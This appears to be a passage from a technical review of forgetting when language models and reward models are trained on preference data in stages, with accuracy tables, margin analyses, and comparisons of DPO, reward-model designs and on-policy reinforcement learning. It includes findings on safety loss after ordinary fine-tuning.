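A LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct carried over from the first stage to the second. Each of the four pairs of preference sets came from a single public collection. HH-RLHF has separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Fewer than 1% of the prompts overlap between the two sets, and no comparison in one reverses a comparison in the other. HelpSteer2 rates each answer on several qualities. Bhandari and colleagues used these ratings to build one set in which the more verbose of two answers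 is preferred and another in which the more coherent is preferred. PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but its safety differences are much plainer than those in HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback supplied one set for following instructions and one for honesty, two qualities that often go together.

The table gives accuracy relative to the base model, so 50% means no gain over it.

| Collection | Trained first | Trained second | First preference after its own stage | First preference at the end | Second preference at the end |
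|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
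| UltraFeedback | Instructions | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

A loss of ten points is large here because the first stage had not gained much more than that. Helpfulness on HH-RLHF rose 16.1 points above the neutral 50% and then lost 10.7, about two-thirds of the gain. Coherence and PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness each lost more than half of their gains, harmlessness on HH-RLHF lost a third, and verbosity lost a sixth. No preference ended below 50%, so the forgetting was partial in every run.

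The test sets contain between 422 and 1,000 comparisons. Each of the five falls is at least 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so chance in the selection of test comparisons probably doesn't explain them. The three rises are small enough that chance could explain them.

The second preference also ended lower than it would have without the first stage. Helpfulness on HH-RLHF reached 66.1% when the model learned it first, but only 57.8% when the model learned it after harmlessness. Harmlessness on HH-RLHF, coherence and PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness also ended 6 to 9 points lower when learned second. Backward transfer doesn't measure this loss, because it is calculated only on earlier sets.

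### Opposition and erosion

Bhandari and colleagues also tested each first-stage model on the preference it had not yet learned. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy from 50% to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. Training on either set reduced accuracy on the other even when there was no earlier learning to lose, so it's no surprise that the second stage weakened the first preference in both orders.

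In two other runs, training on the second set barely changed the base model's results on the first preference. Verbosity training left the base model's coherence at 51.2%, but lowered coherence by 9 points in a model that had already learned it. Harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF left the base model's helpfulness at 51.4%, but later removed 9.9 points of learned helpfulness. In both runs, the new training moved the model back towards the base model's behaviour on the old comparisons rather than teaching it the opposite preference. In the other six runs, the effect on the base model had the same sign as the later change. A developer could therefore use this test, which takes little compute, to detect when a second set directly opposes the earlier preference, but not when it only erodes it.

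Helpfulness training may have preserved harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF because it also taught some harmlessness. Harmlessness stayed at about 96% after the helpfulness stage, which Bhandari and colleagues attribute to the strong training signal for harmlessness. But helpfulness training alone had raised harmlessness from 50% to 73.5%, perhaps because most of the preferred helpful answers in that dataset are benign. A fairer test of their explanation would train on harmlessness first and then on preferences that lower it, such as the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF.

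UltraFeedback is an even weaker test of forgetting. Training on honesty alone brought instruction-following to 85.8%, slightly above the 85.1% from training on instruction-following itself. A model learns nearly the same thing from both sets, so the second stage amounted to more training on the first.

Bhandari and colleagues didn't train a model on both sets at once, so it remains unclear whether the losses on HH-RLHF reflect interference or conflict. The small overlap in prompts suggests that a model could learn to treat the two kinds of request differently, which would make much of the loss avoidable.

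### The effect of order

The order in which the model learned the two preferences determined which one's score fell, but it hardly changed the average across both. The two orders ended about 2 points apart on HH-RLHF and no more than 1 point apart on the other collections. Learning a preference second didn't guarantee it a higher final score. Harmlessness on HH-RLHF ended at 61.4% when learned first and 59.7% when learned second, a difference within sampling error.

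The order of training can matter more when there are more than two stages, though most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scores. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models on six social-reasoning environments and found that the effects between them depend on direction. Training on one bargaining environment raised the score on another by 0.317, while training on the second raised the score on the first by 0.184. Training on some environments substantially reduced performance on others, and the paper concludes that sequential training is path-dependent.

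Nvidia's researchers put RLHF before the mathematics and programming stages in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) because it made answers less verbose and repetitive, which left more of a limited answer length for reasoning. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that later stages "rarely degrade" results in earlier domains, but they added a step to recover the losses that did occur. In that step, the model learns to match the earlier checkpoint that performed best in each domain. Their model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Most of their domains have answers that a program can check, so later stages may affect human preferences differently.

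### Which comparisons change

The average margin can fall because every margin falls a little or because a few fall a lot. To tell these apart, Bhandari and colleagues divided the test comparisons into four equal groups by their margin after the first stage. The bottom quarter contains comparisons that the model barely ranked correctly or got wrong, and the top quarter contains those it ranked most confidently. The researchers measured the average change in margin within each group, in log-probability per token. A change of 0.1 alters the ratio between the two answers' per-token probabilities by about 10%.

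| Earlier preference, then later one | Bottom quarter | Second | Third | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
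| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

Here a minus sign means that the earlier preference weakened. (Bhandari and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

On UltraFeedback, the margin for instruction-following nearly doubled during honesty training, from 8.2 to 15.1, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points. The model became far more confident about comparisons it already ranked correctly, which raised the average margin without correcting many mistakes. The top quarter of comparisons accounted for 64% of the total gain in per-token margin, and for 77% when the two preferences were trained in the other order.

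Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF shows a weaker version of the same pattern. The average margin rose while accuracy fell. The largest gain was again in the top quarter, and only 51% of the comparisons improved.

HH-RLHF helpfulness fell most in the top quarter, so the second stage weakened the comparisons the model seemed to have learned best. Part of this drop may come from the sorting. A comparison reaches the top quarter partly because the first stage happened to push it unusually far, and any further training is likely to undo some of that. When training on coherence was followed by verbosity, the bottom quarter rose by 0.035 and the top quarter fell by 0.019, which fits this explanation well. But this kind of regression can't explain the UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF results, where the top quarter moved further ahead.

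The per-token measure also makes one of the five losses less clear. The verbosity preference weakened during coherence training by both accuracy and the usual DPO margin, which sums log-probabilities over all tokens, but measured per token it strengthened on 61% of comparisons. The choice between a sum and an average matters more here than elsewhere because the preferred answers in this set tend to be longer.

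### What right angles can show

The gradient cosines described earlier, which averaged between −0.007 and +0.028, are only weak evidence against direct opposition. Near-right angles are normal in an adapter with 83,886,080 trainable numbers, where two random directions have a typical cosine of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{83{,}886{,}080}} \approx 0.0001.$$

Six of the eight averages are at least 15 times larger than this, so although they are small, they aren't obviously noise. The change in the old loss depends on the lengths of the old gradient and the update as well as on the cosine, and about 281 such changes add up over the HH-RLHF runs. The study doesn't report the gradients' lengths, so we can't tell whether a cosine of −0.007 is negligible.

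The cosines also predict behaviour poorly. Harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF had the largest cosine, +0.028, so it should have helped the earlier helpfulness preference. The average margin rose, as Bhandari and colleagues point out, but accuracy fell by 9.9 points.

In a second test, they compared the adapter before and after the second stage. It moved by 4.5% to 16.1% of its length, almost at right angles to its earlier position, and they infer that later training moves "sideways" and doesn't reverse what came before. But most of that length was never learned. In LoRA's product $BA$, $B$ starts at zero while $A$ starts with random numbers. By default, the software library that Bhandari and colleagues used draws the entries of an $A$ with $m$ columns evenly from between $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a matrix of rank $r$ contributes about $r/3$ to the adapter's squared length. With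 rank 32 and 224 adapted matrices, the starting numbers alone give a length of

$$\sqrt{224 \times \tfrac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9.$$

The reported lengths after the first stage range from 48.8 to 49.4, so the percentages and angles mainly compare the second stage with random starting values. Almost any update would be nearly perpendicular to those values. Comparing the second stage's change with the first stage's change would be more informative.

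Even a true right angle at the start may not last. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, begin with the case in which it would protect earlier learning. If an update of length $\eta$ points in a random direction among $n$ weights, the expected damage to an earlier skill is about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the skill's Fisher information over all weights. Because $n$ is in the billions, a random update would do little harm, even if a few directions are very sensitive.

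Training updates aren't random, though, and the gradient changes as the weights move. Let $g$ be the new task's gradient at the starting weights $\theta^*$. After training for a short time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term is the initial direction, which may avoid the sensitive directions completely. The second comes from the curvature of the new task's loss and can bend the path towards them. If only the second term moves the path in the sensitive directions, that movement grows as $t^2$. The damage grows as the square of the movement, or $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the gradients overlapped from the start, doubling the time would multiply the damage by only four.

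This explains how forgetting could occur without direct opposition, but doesn't show that it happened this way in Bhandari and colleagues' runs. The result covers only early training and assumes that the path bends towards sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under this condition, but they did not measure the bend because doing so takes too much computation for large models. They tested a simpler overlap score on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The score mostly separated harmful from harmless training data when they updated all the weights, but had no clear relationship with harm when they used LoRA.

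### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

Bhandari and colleagues' numbers come from one model, two stages and one listed random seed. Other seeds could change the size of the losses, and perhaps turn some of the smaller ones into gains. They also used fixed pairs of answers rather than answers the model wrote itself. *OrthAlign* (2025) tested written answers and reports that DPO on harmlessness alone reduced a model's helpfulness win rate from 50% to 36%.

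Safety studies provide more evidence about written answers, though their later training stage usually uses worked examples rather than preferences. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after training on harmless general instructions. Springer and colleagues found some increase in harmfulness with every dataset they tried. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Bhandari and colleagues used, became substantially less safe after unprotected LoRA training on school mathematics problems.

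Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, reached a less alarming result in tests that included the same model and the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings each, and measured safety after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common, so an experiment that stops after one or two passes may measure the model at its least safe. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest Llama model was worse on average. Accuracy on the new task was usually highest after the last pass, so a developer would most likely keep that version.

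Some of the apparent forgetting also came from how the answers were judged. After training on multiple-choice questions, models sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusals could lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety*, which they cite, reports that the randomness setting used to generate answers can also change the measured safety substantially.

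Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared models specialised for medicine with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its starting model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Clinical training therefore doesn't always weaken refusals, but the hospital in the earlier example can't assume that its own training won't.

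Refusal behavior that a model has lost may also be easier to restore than it was to teach the first time. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that puts refusals into effect, and that this explains both why safety training is fragile and why it can be recovered.

### Losses in released models

Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in almost 30 combinations of model and training method, most of them public releases. They compared each model with its starting point on 12 benchmarks, question by question, and corrected for guessing. They found mostly low to moderate losses and concluded that training in sequence does not automatically erode earlier knowledge.

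The safety and truthfulness results allow a fairly controlled comparison, because four of the models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Later training | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1: a small set of reasoning examples | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| OpenThinker: a large, mixed set | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| OpenThinker3: a large, mixed set | 8.7 | 7.5 |
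| Nemotron Code Reasoning: a large set on programming | 14.2 | 8.6 |

The narrow programming data caused the most forgetting. Harmon and colleagues suggest that a broader mixture of domains reduces forgetting, although the models also differ in other ways. Larger models also seem to forget less. With the s1.1 data, newly wrong answers in this category fell from 7.5% at 7 billion parameters to 5.3% at 14 billion and 4.5% at 32 billion.

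The models in these tests lost about the same proportion of safety knowledge as of other knowledge. The programming model lost 28% of its starting model's knowledge, both about safety and truthfulness and overall. OpenMath2, a mathematics model with 8 billion parameters, had the heaviest losses in the study, at 54% for safety and truthfulness and 53% overall.

Two features of the study probably make forgetting look milder than in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment. Developers tend not to release models that have clearly deteriorated, so the sample leaves out some of the worst cases. The safety category consists of multiple-choice questions about ethics, law, common misconceptions and unsafe content, which a model can still answer correctly after it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

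## Do reward models forget as policies do?

RLHF trains a reward model and a policy, and either can forget. Suppose the hospital updates its reward model on the physicians' comparisons, and the model stops scoring refusals above instructions for poisoning someone. Any policy later trained against it may learn to give those instructions, even if it refused before. If only the policy has forgotten, the hospital could retrain it using a reward model that still favours refusals, which would require suitable prompts but none of the old comparisons. Because developers can reuse a reward model across tasks, as Wu notes, damage to it can also affect more than one task.

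The DPO results partly answer this question, because a policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward. When Bhandari and colleagues measured forgetting in such a policy, they were also measuring it in a reward. After their model learned harmlessness and then helpfulness from HH-RLHF, its average harmlessness margin had fallen by 24%, from 0.925 to 0.707. But a separate reward model has a different output and often different training settings, so it could forget more than the policy did, or less.

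### Text reward models trained in stages

Direct tests on text reward models are scarce. The clearest, *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, then on comparisons from one of four domains (academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art). ChatGPT wrote the domain answers while playing a role, such as an experienced researcher or a witty talk-show host. No person judged the domain comparisons. In the academic set, for example, the researcher's answer automatically counted as better than the other three roles' answers and a plain answer to the same question.

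Accuracy on the general comparisons fell during domain training. It fell faster when the reward model started from Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA language model fine-tuned on worked examples, than when it started from LLaMA itself. Two changes slowed the loss. One was to add two more collections of general comparisons to the first stage, which lowered average domain accuracy from 83.1% to 82.2%. The other was to make the reward model also predict the text of the preferred answers during domain training:

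$$L = L_{\text{ranking}} + \mu\, L_{\text{text}}.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the model kept much more of its general accuracy, while domain accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 82.9%. With $\mu = 1$, domain accuracy fell substantially. The extra term uses only the new domain's text, so a developer who has lost the old comparisons can still apply it. It may work by keeping the model's internal features useful for language in general, which limits how much the ranking loss can change them.

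The general stage also helped the model learn the new preferences. Without it, the LLaMA-based model averaged 77.9% on the domain comparisons, about 5 points lower.

Cheng and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain, so their results cover two stages, not a sequence of four domains. Training one model on their four sets in sequence would also make it hard to distinguish forgetting from conflict between the sets. The academic set ranks the researcher's answer above the talk-show host's, and the entertainment set reverses that ranking for the same question. A reward model given only the question and the answer can't fit both rankings.

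Some developers train reward models in stages. *Command A* (2025) describes one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, followed by about 350,000 higher-quality ones. It also reports a "catastrophic collapse" on a second pass over the same data, but attributes this to memorisation, which is a different problem from forgetting an earlier preference.

CPPO and COPR, which a later section covers, mainly protect the policy, although COPR also has a module for scoring answers.

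### How a damaged reward misleads a policy

Robotics experiments show the consequences more directly. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) adapted reward models for simulated tasks to a new style, such as closing a drawer from the right, then trained policies on the adapted rewards. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 comparisons, the drawer reward was high only in a narrow region, and the policy learned to avoid the left side of the drawer at the expense of closing it.

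On a button-pressing task, policies trained on the fine-tuned reward scored 210 on the original objective. Policies scored 1,044 with FLoRA, which freezes the original reward model and trains a low-rank adapter, and 1,035 with fine-tuning on the original and new comparisons together. Policies trained on the first fine-tuned reward also scored worse on the new style than those trained with FLoRA (−22 against −13), perhaps because a robot that never reaches the button has little chance to press it in the preferred way.

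A program generated the comparisons from the sum of the original reward and the style reward, with an error rate of about 10%. The new labels therefore still favoured doing the original task, so conflict is unlikely to explain the loss. Marta and colleagues attribute it to overfitting on a small dataset.

The same problem appeared on a physical four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person. After being adapted to stay on one side, it succeeded in 10% of 20 trials with ordinary fine-tuning and in 65% with FLoRA. SURF, which automatically enlarges the set of comparisons, reached 75%, but the robot nearly collided with the person in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for FLoRA. These reward models are far smaller than a language model, and each learned only one new style. A second style would need either another adapter or further changes to the first.

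### Updating an image reward model by projection

A reward model can become outdated without forgetting anything. *HPSv3++* (2026) starts from HPSv3, a reward model trained mainly on images from older generators to score how well an image satisfies a text prompt. As reinforcement learning improved a newer generator, its images became more alike, and the spread of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. This narrower spread gave the generator less guidance about which images were better.

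To update the model, the researchers collected about 212,000 comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator not represented in the original training data. People gave separate judgments of how closely an image followed the prompt and how good it looked. The researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model underneath HPSv3 with a newer 8-billion-parameter one, then trained all its weights in one pass over the new comparisons. They used orthogonal gradient descent, which Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2019.

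At each step, the program computes one gradient, $g_B$, from a batch of new comparisons and another, $g_A$, from a batch of old ones. If their inner product is positive, the program uses $g_B$ unchanged. Otherwise it replaces $g_B$ with a version that no longer points against the old gradient:

$$g_B' = g_B - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{g_A \cdot g_A}\, g_A.$$

In the earlier example with two weights, training on B pushes the weights along $(-1, 2)$, while A's comparisons push along $(1, 0)$. The inner product is −1, so the rule changes the step to $(-1,2) + (1,0) = (0,2)$. This moves the weights from $(2,0)$ to $(2,2)$, the solution that fits both sets.

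A second stage froze the language and vision layers and trained three other components: the scoring head, the part that merges visual information, and a new module that estimates how capable the image generator is. It also used unlabelled images from several generators. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Version | Old comparisons | New: appearance | New: following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
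| Newer base, before the new data | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After projected training | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

After projected training, the model lost only 1.1 points on the old comparisons and gained 7.5 and 12.4 points on the new ones. However, the first row shows the model before it had seen any new comparisons, so the table doesn't show how much forgetting ordinary fine-tuning would have caused. Training also used a low learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and a single pass, which may explain much of the stability.

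There is reason to doubt that projection produced most of the benefit. The component it removes, as a fraction of the gradient's length, equals the absolute value of the cosine between the two gradients. If those cosines were as close to zero as the ones Bhandari and colleagues measured, a typical correction would be around 1% or less. AdamW, the optimiser used here, also rescales each weight's gradient separately after the projection, so the actual step need not be perpendicular to $g_A$. The method also uses all 285,000 old training comparisons. A developer who still has them could train on both the old and new sets instead, which would be the natural baseline.

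One likely source of the 10-point rise in the second stage is a loss term that ranks images from different generators, because older preference datasets often compare images across generators. The model was probably not relearning what it had forgotten, since its accuracy on the old comparisons had barely fallen. On two other older benchmarks, the final model was slightly less accurate than the original HPSv3, at 66.0% against 66.8% on ImageReward and 70.5% against 72.2% on PickScore.

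### An intact reward beside a policy that forgets

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested the two parts of one agent separately. The world model, which has 17 million parameters, predicts what will happen next and how much reward will follow. The actor, which is the policy, trains on sequences that the world model generates. The agent learned four simulated grid tasks in order, such as unlocking a door or getting past lava. A memory buffer stored all its experience, and the world model kept training on it.

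The actor lost the second task, in which it has to cross a room with obstacles, in all three runs. Its final scores were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, where 0.6 counted as a pass. To test the reward predictor, Nijjer computed

$$D = \text{mean predicted reward at successes} - \text{mean predicted reward at unrewarded steps},$$

and divided its value at the end of training by its value just after the task's own stage. For the task that the actor forgot, the ratios were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01, so the predictor had lost essentially nothing.

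The predictor also remained accurate in the situations the drifted actor encountered. $D$ was 0.87 there, compared with 0.90 on selected older episodes, and the predictor assigned no reward to failures. It needs this accuracy to reliably guide a drifted policy back.

Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the actor using only imagined sequences. Reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but imitation worked in all of them. In imitation, the actor generated sequences, the frozen model scored them, and the actor learned to copy the best quarter. Its scores rose from 0.38, 0.66 and 0.66 to 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85. Repeating this imitation throughout training, a method Nijjer calls dream rehearsal, kept all four tasks above the pass mark in every run. Copying successful real episodes from the buffer also passed every time, but averaged 0.68 on the vulnerable task, compared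 with 0.82 for dream rehearsal.

The equivalent for a language model would be to sample its answers to old kinds of prompts, score them with a preserved reward model, and train the language model on the best ones. Nijjer's results support this only as a hypothesis. The rewards came from the environment, which defines success exactly, not from people who disagree with one another. Replay also maintained the predictor throughout, so the experiment did not test a reward model trained on one preference set after another without the old data.

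Even an accurate predictor can produce a bad policy if the training procedure misapplies it. Nijjer's first scoring rule kept counting predicted value after an imagined sequence had ended. On one lava task, 10% to 38% of the sequences it selected for imitation ended with the agent walking into the lava. The corrected rule stops counting when the sequence ends and ranks sequences that achieve a reward above those that are only predicted to achieve one.

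A learned reward may also work only for the policy that trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) tested this on a simulated running task by training new policies from scratch on finished reward models. Longer joint training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse, probably because the comparisons came to show mostly good running and little of the behavior that leads up to it. A policy that has drifted far enough could also reach behavior that the comparisons rarely covered.

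### A shared body with separate heads

Researchers tried to share parts of a reward across tasks before large language models were common. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton's *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) inferred rewards from demonstrations, one task at a time. It described each task's reward as $\theta_t = L s_t$, where $L$ holds components shared across tasks and $s_t$ selects a few of them for task $t$. Learning a new task changes $L$, which can improve or damage the rewards for earlier tasks. Mendez and colleagues later used a similar factorisation for policies. A later section covers related methods that keep policy updates in separate subspaces.

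Many recent reward models share most of their layers, the body, and have a small scoring head for each preference. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) writes the score for preference $k$ as

$$r_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot f_\theta(x,y),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the body's description of the answer and $w_k$ is the head. Training a new head leaves $w_A$ untouched, and two heads can hold opposite preferences without conflict. To train a policy, though, someone still has to decide which head to use or how to combine their scores.

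Separate heads don't protect the body. Suppose $d$ is the difference between the body's descriptions of the preferred and rejected answers, and training on B changes it by $\Delta d$. A's margin becomes

$$w_A \cdot (d + \Delta d) = w_A \cdot d + w_A \cdot \Delta d.$$

With $w_A = (2,0)$ and $d = (1,0)$, the margin is 2. If $d$ changes by $\Delta d = (-1.5, 0.5)$, the margin falls to −1 and A's ranking reverses, even though A's head is unchanged.

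Nijjer observed this kind of failure when he froze a competent actor and let the world model underneath it keep training. The actor's scores on its old task dropped to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. Heads that continued to train on replayed data, such as the reward predictor, adapted as the body changed.

Freezing the body removes the problem, since $\Delta d$ is then zero. *IntelliAsk* (2026) does this in a reward model for research questions, where each criterion has its own small Transformer head on a frozen language model. A new head could be added later without changing the old scores, but it could only use the features the frozen body already computes. If the body doesn't represent whether a dose is correct, a simple head can't learn to reward correct doses.

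These designs mostly address preferences that are available together. *MOSLIM* (2025) gives one reward model several heads, each classifying how strongly an answer shows a quality such as helpfulness. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) fits ratings for several qualities at once. Their results therefore don't show how well separate heads would retain earlier preferences if the preferences arrived in sequence.

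*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes avoiding the later training. Its reward model infers the current preference from example comparisons in the prompt, so adapting to a new group doesn't change its weights. But the developer has to keep examples of each preference and supply the right ones whenever the model scores an answer.

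## Does reinforcement learning on the model's own answers forget less?

RLHF is on-policy, meaning that it trains the model on answers the model has just written. DPO and supervised fine-tuning are usually offline, meaning that they use data collected before training began. DPO learns from comparisons between answers, while supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers written by people or another model.

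Several research groups have found that a model loses less of its old ability when it learns a new task on-policy, meaning from its own answers. Nearly all of their experiments involve skills with checkable answers, so the finding may not hold for preferences.

Most of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, the successful ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

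### The nearest solution to a new task

A new task often has many solutions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy training tends towards the solution closest to the starting policy, while supervised fine-tuning moves towards whichever solution its examples demonstrate.

Suppose a model can give two correct answers to a prompt. It gives answer A 40% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. In an idealised form of on-policy training, the developer samples from the model, discards the wrong answers and fits the model to the rest. The model then gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher that always gives B moves the model to 100% B. The KL divergence of the new policy from the starting one is $\log 2 = 0.69$ after on-policy training and $\log 10 = 2.30$ after supervised fine-tuning. The minimum for any policy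 that is always correct is 0.69 here, and $-\log p$ in general, where $p$ is the starting model's probability of answering correctly.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training converges to this nearest solution when the reward is either 0 or 1 and the policies belong to a restricted mathematical family. Neural networks don't generally belong to that family, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a language model will converge to this solution.

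Their second claim is that the following quantity predicts forgetting:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ is the trained one. The divergence averages over the starting policy's answers, so it is large when the trained policy has become unlikely to give them. The RLHF penalty uses the reverse divergence, which averages over the trained policy's answers. A developer can compute either on the new task's prompts, without old data.

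One experiment tested this claim on a small network, so that it could be repeated hundreds of times. The network first learned from 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. It then trained only on digits, where it had to tell odd from even, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct label. One supervised version labelled every even image 0 and every odd image 1. Another used 0 and 4 for even images and 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, and the network forgot less about clothing than in the supervised versions at the same accuracy on digits.

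Forgetting followed the same curve for every method when plotted against the divergence. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.96$). The divergence in the reverse direction, which the proof uses, predicted forgetting nearly as well ($R^2 = 0.93$). Measures of how far the weights had moved were less predictive, with $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.58, even when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC.

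This correlation could arise because longer training increases both quantities. Shenfeld and colleagues provide better evidence with a supervised run, for which they chose labels as close as possible to the starting policy. The model forgot less in this run than with reinforcement learning, so closeness to the starting policy seems to matter more than the algorithm.

The language-model experiments trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, answer science questions or use software tools. Six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, knowledge, instruction-following and programming measured how much it forgot. Scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly flat as the model learned the new task using GRPO with no KL penalty, but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply during the mathematics training. The divergence predicted forgetting less well than in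 the small network, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker prediction to noisy estimates, and say they can't yet explain why a shift on the new task damages old abilities.

### Fresh answers or negative examples?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

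| Method | Source of answers | Also learns from wrong answers | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Better retained |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No | Better retained |
| SimPO | Fixed data | Yes | Less well retained |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed data | No | Less well retained |

The source of the answers made the difference. SimPO is a relative of DPO that compares a correct answer with an incorrect one without a reference model. Its result suggests that offline data may partly cause the forgetting under sequential DPO, although the comparison did not include DPO itself.

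The fixed answers came from other models, so the table doesn't show whether they caused forgetting because another model wrote them or because they were written before training. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the prompts once before training and was then fine-tuned on its correct answers. For a similar gain on the new task, the models still forgot more than with GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of every pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. The answers therefore have to be fairly recent, but not new for every update. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions.

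The advantage also depends on what the starting model can already do. Supervised fine-tuning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, and reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the samples come from the target in the first case and from the model itself in the second. Chen, Razin and colleagues simulated both with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, it had to move away from the old curve to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning forgot slightly more: its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.70, against 0.64 for supervised fine-tuning. When the model had a second curve to move, reinforcement learning left the old one almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12.

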